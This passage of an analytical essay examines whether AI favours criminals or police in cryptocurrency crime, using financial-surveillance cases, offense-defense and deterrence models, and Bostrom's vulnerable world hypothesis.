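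Governments have already used payment records this way without much help from AI. During the truckers' protests of February 2022, Canada used emergency powers to have banks freeze around 280 accounts without court orders, and police sent exchanges a list of cryptocurrency addresses to block. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the government had acted unreasonably and violated protesters' rights. Russia has imprisoned people for small donations to Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation after banning it as extremist, and bank records helped convict them.

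Even an honest government would flag many innocent people if it screened everybody. At the 0.2% false-alarm rate in Weber's test, checking 100 million legitimate payments would produce about 200,000 wrong flags. Each might lead to a frozen account or a visit from the police.

American law offers limited protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that people have no constitutional expectation of privacy in records held by their bank. In 2018 it required a warrant for a week or more of phone location data, because such data reveals so much about a person's life. But in *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), a federal appeals court declined to extend that reasoning to bitcoin. Police can read the blockchain without asking anyone, and can usually get an exchange's records with a subpoena, which requires less evidence than a warrant.

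The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use only a profile of a person to predict whether they will commit a crime, and it sets strict rules for many other police uses of AI. But lawmakers said these rules weren't meant for the administrative work of financial intelligence units, the offices that analyse reports of suspected money laundering, so the rules don't cover some of the AI uses that worry civil libertarians most.

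Defenders of tracing reply that police can start from a known crime, follow the money from the address that received it, and ask one exchange for one customer's name, without opening files on people who never touched the stolen coins. Courts can also narrow an excessive demand. In 2016 the US tax authority sought records on roughly 500,000 Coinbase customers. When Coinbase resisted, the authority reduced its demand to about 14,000 people with larger transactions, and a judge then limited which documents it could have.

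The reply is right that most investigations, such as those into a robbery or a ransomware attack, rarely need more than this. But tracing software works quickly because companies have already grouped and labelled addresses across the whole blockchain, so even a narrow search depends on an index that covers everyone. The effort of searching it used to discourage speculative searches. Now the restraint has to come from rules, such as requiring a case number for each search, keeping a log that an outsider can inspect, and making police get a warrant before they put names to large numbers of addresses.

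Cryptography could make some checks less intrusive. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and four co-authors described a kind of mixer called a privacy pool. It would work much like Tornado Cash, except somebody withdrawing money could also prove it came from a set of approved deposits. An exchange could then turn away known stolen funds without learning its honest customers' histories. But somebody would still have to decide which deposits to approve, and money from a theft nobody has noticed yet would pass the check.

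## Does AI favour evasion or enforcement?

Offenders and police can both use AI, so adding up each side's gains doesn't settle who ends up ahead. Military theorists study a similar problem, the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack.

### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how this balance changes when both sides increase their spending. In one of their models, an attacker and a defender search the same program for flaws. Each finds some at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If the program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect this many usable flaws:

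*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker gets nine usable ones. If each finds 50, the attacker gets 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to nine, and if each finds all 100, the attacker gets none. Equal growth in the number of flaws each side finds therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

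1. At any single point, a full defence stops the attack.
2. With enough spending, the defender can fully defend every point.
3. At lower spending, the attacker can find poorly defended points.
4. The attack fails overall if it fails everywhere, but success at even one point does real damage.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because huge numbers of interceptors would interfere with one another. If each attacking missile faces one interceptor with a 50% chance of hitting it, on average five missiles out of ten get through, and 50 out of 100, so growth on both sides always helps the attacker.

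The software model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, so in practice defenders must find old flaws faster than new ones appear. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large American companies that got early access to Anthropic's Mythos model through Project Glasswing with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese companies, the American companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

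But the number of exploited flaws didn't change. When a company discloses two or three times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share exploited falls by half or two-thirds. Attackers' tools were probably improving too, so holding the number steady may count as a success. Still, attackers haven't run out of usable flaws, which is what would happen in the later stage of the model.

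Some of the effort also moved elsewhere. Independent researchers who had worked only on these companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Attackers may well have done the same. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) also points out that greater investment in defence helps only if defenders actually invest more.

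### Does policing meet the conditions?

Policing easily meets the third and fourth conditions. Whether it meets the first depends on where the offender lives. Detectives who work full-time on a fraud ring in their own city will probably shut it down. Police from several countries spent years pursuing LockBit's leader in Russia. He was identified, charged and sanctioned, but not arrested.

The second condition is the main problem. A program has a limited number of flaws, but offences have no such limit, because an agent can always attempt another fraud for a few dollars. Policing is therefore more like missile defence than like the search for flaws. If offences and police both double, the chance of punishment stays the same, but twice as many crimes go unpunished. Repairing software looks like a better investment in this respect, since each repair can stop any number of attacks.

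*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the balance can refer to cost, damage, difficulty or stability, and questions whether it is very useful to ask which side AI favours. The choice of measure matters for enforcement too, because the chance that a crime is punished and the number of unpunished crimes can rise together.

### A model of punishment

Becker's condition makes an offence worthwhile when the chance of punishment, *p*, is low enough. Suppose a state has an enforcement budget *B*, each successful case costs *k* on average (including the investigations that fail), and people commit *N* offences. Then

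*p* = *B* / (*kN*)

If AI multiplies offences by *n* and divides the cost per case by *d*, the chance of punishment changes from *p* to *p* × *d*/*n*. Punishment becomes more likely if *d* is larger than *n* and less likely if *d* is smaller. The table uses made-up numbers and a budget of $10 million.

| | Offences | Cost per case | Cases the budget covers | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
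| Before AI | 1,000 | $100,000 | 100 | 10% |
| AI helps police more (*n* = 2, *d* = 5) | 2,000 | $20,000 | 500 | 25% |
| AI helps offenders more (*n* = 5, *d* = 2) | 5,000 | $50,000 | 200 | 4% |

A 25% chance would deter a fraud ring that breaks even at 14%, but a 4% chance wouldn't. If AI also cuts the ring's costs, raising its break-even point to 17%, police who start at 10% won't deter it until *d* reaches 1.7 times *n*. Even in the second row, 1,500 offences go unpunished, up from 900, until the greater risk starts to deter people.

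Many offenders face much less risk than this. *The policy construction of illegal markets* estimates that there are barely 1,000 American money-laundering convictions a year and many tens of thousands of serious launderers. If there are 50,000, about 2% are convicted each year. A launderer who breaks even at a 14% risk would carry on if the risk fell to 1%, and *d* would have to be seven times *n* to make stopping worthwhile. AI will therefore change behaviour most where the risk is already close to the break-even point.

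The model assumes that each offence needs its own case, which is wrong when one person commits hundreds. One arrest could settle the cases of all 395 organisations in the PaperCut campaign. If AI mostly lets existing offenders commit more crimes, the number of cases rises much less than the number of offences.

### What AI can't speed up

Some of the cost of a case has nothing to do with information. Officers have to make the arrest, a jail has to hold the suspect and a court has to hear the evidence. Suppose these take up $40,000 of the $100,000. If AI makes everything else ten times cheaper, the case still costs $46,000, so *d* is only about 2.2. Even if everything else were free, *d* would be 2.5. In general, if AI can't reduce a share *s* of the cost, *d* can't exceed 1/*s*. With five times as many offences, this police force would have at most a 5% chance of punishing each one, half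 of what it had before.

Arrests abroad lower this ceiling further. If extradition adds another $100,000 that AI can't reduce, the case costs $200,000, and *d* can't exceed about 1.4. If the offender's government refuses to hand over its residents, the state can't secure an arrest however much it spends. It can then only make the crime less profitable, by repairing systems and freezing money.

But *s* depends partly on the law. Norway can normally impose its surcharge on undeclared cryptocurrency without an arrest or criminal trial. Once an exchange reports the holdings, software could do most of the remaining work, so *d* could be very large. Governments may be tempted to replace more prosecutions with such penalties, which would harm people whom the software wrongly flags.

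Offenders have bottlenecks too. A gang that can break into ten times as many companies still has to persuade victims to pay and then cash out. In 2025, ransomware gangs named 50% more victims but earned no more than the year before. So *n* can be large without making crime much more profitable.

### Who adopts AI first

Whether evaders or enforcers get AI first may matter as much as how much it helps each side. Baker and Miceli (2024) show that when police have a fixed budget, the same society can settle at either a low or a high crime rate, because many crimes can overwhelm the police and make each one safer to commit.

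Suppose police can handle 100 cases a year. Five hundred people would commit an offence at any risk, and another 1,500 would do so only if the chance of punishment were below 14%. If only the 500 offend, the chance is 20%, so the others don't offend. If all 2,000 offend, the chance is 5%, so nobody has a reason to stop.

Now suppose AI doubles the first group to 1,000 and also doubles the number of cases the police can handle. If the police get AI first, the 1,000 face a 20% chance of being caught and the other 1,500 stay honest. If the offenders get it first, the chance falls to 10%, so the 1,500 join in and it drops to 4%. Once the police have AI too, the chance rises only to 8%, so the 1,500 keep offending. The order of adoption therefore determines whether there are 1,000 offenders or 2,500, even though *n* and *d* equal two in both cases.

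Police in the second situation may be able to escape it. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) recommends concentrating on some offenders until they stop, then moving on to others. With 200 cases a year, the police could divide the 2,500 offenders into five equal groups and announce which one they will pursue first. Its members would face a 40% chance of punishment, and the 300 who can be deterred would quit. Thirty cases a year would be enough to keep those 300 from starting again, leaving 170 for the next group. In this example, 200 cases a year is just enough to work through all five groups.

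Concentrating enforcement on one group fails if offenders can easily switch to another. In *To catch a thief*, Bandyopadhyay, Cabrales and Das (2026) model offenders who choose where to operate. They find that a state with a fixed budget does best by matching police to the value at stake in each place where crime occurs. Someone with AI agents can switch from attacking hospitals to attacking schools the same afternoon. Concentration should therefore work better if police group offenders by something hard to change, such as the city they live in.

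### The case for evasion

AI agents let one person attack many targets within hours, while investigators can wait months for foreign records. Hinton reports that GuidePoint expects more attacks on organisations that used to be too small to be worth a criminal's time. The security company CrowdStrike found that 88% of the activity using publicly released attack methods against internet-facing systems in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the methods' release.

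Few of these attackers need to be experts. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) argues that small criminals probably won't all become advanced hackers, but that many will likely buy services that write their phishing messages, adapt known attacks and guide them once they are inside a network. Such services are enough to increase *n*, because most victims have ordinary weaknesses.

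Replacing accomplices with AI agents also makes cases more expensive to solve. An informant can save police months of work, so *k* rises when offenders have nobody who might inform on them. Two people can also move more easily than ten to a country that won't extradite them. If AI makes small groups more mobile, more of them may end up where *d* hardly affects their chance of arrest.

Offenders can also use AI to make the police's AI less useful. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares what an extra unit of AI does for an attacker and for a defender. Once both use AI, the attacker's AI also weakens the defender's existing tools, and the defender loses more the more it has invested. Launderers might use AI to work out which patterns tracing software looks for and avoid them.

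### The case for enforcement

Police may need only one mistake to identify an offender, so the risk of exposure grows with each attack. Suppose each attack has a 0.5% chance of exposing the person behind it. The chance of exposure would be about 5% over ten attacks and 86% over 395. The real chance may be lower, because mistakes aren't independent and a careful procedure may stay safe however often an agent repeats it. But if the procedure has a flaw, all 395 attacks would leave evidence.

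Blockchains preserve payment records, so investigators can apply new tracing tools to old transactions. Launderers can adapt their next payment to avoid today's tracing methods, but they can't change the payments they made in 2020. Anyone considering a crime therefore has to guess what police software will be able to do in ten years. In the United States, this threat is limited because prosecutors have only five years to bring charges for most federal crimes, although spending or laundering the money later can be a new offence.

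States also have far more money. The FBI's budget is about $11 billion a year, more than ten times what all ransomware gangs are known to have taken in 2025, though most of the budget goes on other work. However, in a model in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), attackers first respond to a defender's extra spending by trying harder, then reduce their efforts and finally give up. A rise in attacks soon after police start using AI would therefore be weak evidence that the AI isn't working.

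How the state spends the money matters too. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers a defender who can pay to find flaws or to respond faster to break-ins. When attacks are very cheap, the defender should spend all the extra money on faster responses. Compared with spending it only on finding flaws, this cuts the time attackers spend inside the system by 62% and the defender's total costs by 38%. For stolen cryptocurrency, a faster response means getting chokepoints such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers to freeze it within minutes.

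Finally, the police can lock people up. An AI agent may keep working while its owner is in prison, but it can't get the owner out.

These arguments mostly apply to different offenders. AI should favour enforcement against people who live within reach of the police, offend repeatedly and need to cash out large sums. It should favour evasion by people sheltered by a foreign government, and by those who take small amounts from many victims and can spend cryptocurrency directly. It is harder to say which side AI favours when a domestic fraudster uses AI agents for a single crime. He leaves few clues and has no accomplices who could betray him, but the police need only one lead to arrest him.

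### Better code-breaking and better privacy

These conclusions could change if a mathematical breakthrough made it possible to compute private keys from public ones. Whoever had the method could spend many other people's bitcoin. Police could use it to take coins from an offender who refuses to reveal the password, but thieves could use it too, and bitcoin would lose much of its value unless its users switched to a safer kind of signature in time. Banks and police rely on similar mathematics, so they would also be at risk. A state would gain most from a method it kept secret and rarely used.

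The same method would expose past Monero payments by revealing which of the possible coins each payment spent. Monero's developers could protect future payments, but the old ones would remain on the blockchain for anyone to analyse. Offenders who rely on Monero therefore need its mathematics to hold for as long as prosecutors can charge them.

Better privacy does not require such a breakthrough, because tracing relies largely on users' careless habits, which an AI agent managing their wallets could avoid. Suppose police identify 50% of offenders, 40% through their payments and 10% in other ways. If payments became untraceable and nothing else changed, police would identify only 10%, and the chance of punishment would fall by four-fifths.

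Police would presumably put more effort into searching devices and working undercover, so the real fall would be smaller. Offenders would still need a crowd of honest users to hide among, and that crowd will stay small if exchanges refuse to accept such coins.

### When punishment comes too late

A state that can survive a great deal of unpunished fraud may not survive a single attack with a sufficiently destructive weapon. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out the hypothesis that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become much better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves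 open whether the hypothesis is true.

This could happen, for example, if a technology let small groups cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a world in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people worldwide, might use such a weapon whatever the consequences for themselves. Becker's model offers no way to stop them, because no penalty would deter them.

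Even very effective policing might not be enough. If 1,000 people try and the police have a 99% chance of stopping each one, about ten will succeed. To have a 90% chance of stopping all of them, the police would need about a 99.99% chance of stopping each one.

Bostrom also briefly considers cryptocurrency, suggesting that "some clever cryptoeconomic mechanism design" might make criminal enterprises so much larger or more harmful that only unprecedented surveillance could control them. Ransomware and darknet markets have not become nearly that large or harmful.

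His general remedy for small groups is to watch everybody. In his "High-tech Panopticon", people wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. The encryption that May relied on would offer no protection, because the cameras would record what people typed and what was on their screens.

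Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect a dictator from rebellion or enforce the views of an intolerant majority, and he doesn't make an overall judgement on whether to build it. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* defends him on these grounds against the charge that he presents surveillance as a cure for everything. But the system would take years to build, so Bostrom argues that it may have to exist before anyone knows it is necessary. People would then have to accept the danger of tyranny to guard against a weapon that might never appear.

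Some critics doubt that the danger is large enough to justify this. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we needn't assume technological development will continue. Hanson (2018) doubts in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* that the world is becoming more vulnerable, and warns against relying too much on governance. Few people do want a catastrophe, but this is a weaker objection if one person would be enough to cause it.

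Surveillance might also create more such people. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism makes some of its victims want civilisation destroyed, as happens to a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. He would rather work out in advance which technologies are dangerous and keep societies from becoming totalitarian. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with such motives would reduce the risk from small groups by only 5–10%, since nobody knows even roughly how many it would take to cause a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, doubling the number might not raise the risk very much, though both conclusions depend on a guess.

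Defenders can't always count on better AI to protect them after an attack. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody developed with a somewhat weaker model. This makes it more important to stop people from getting the materials to make such agents.

Bostrom himself describes narrower measures, such as background checks for laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. Like exchange regulation, these measures use chokepoints and leave most people alone. They fail if the dangerous materials are as common as glass and batteries. But if every DNA company checks its orders and refuses the dangerous ones, a customer cannot get around the checks by offering to pay in Monero.
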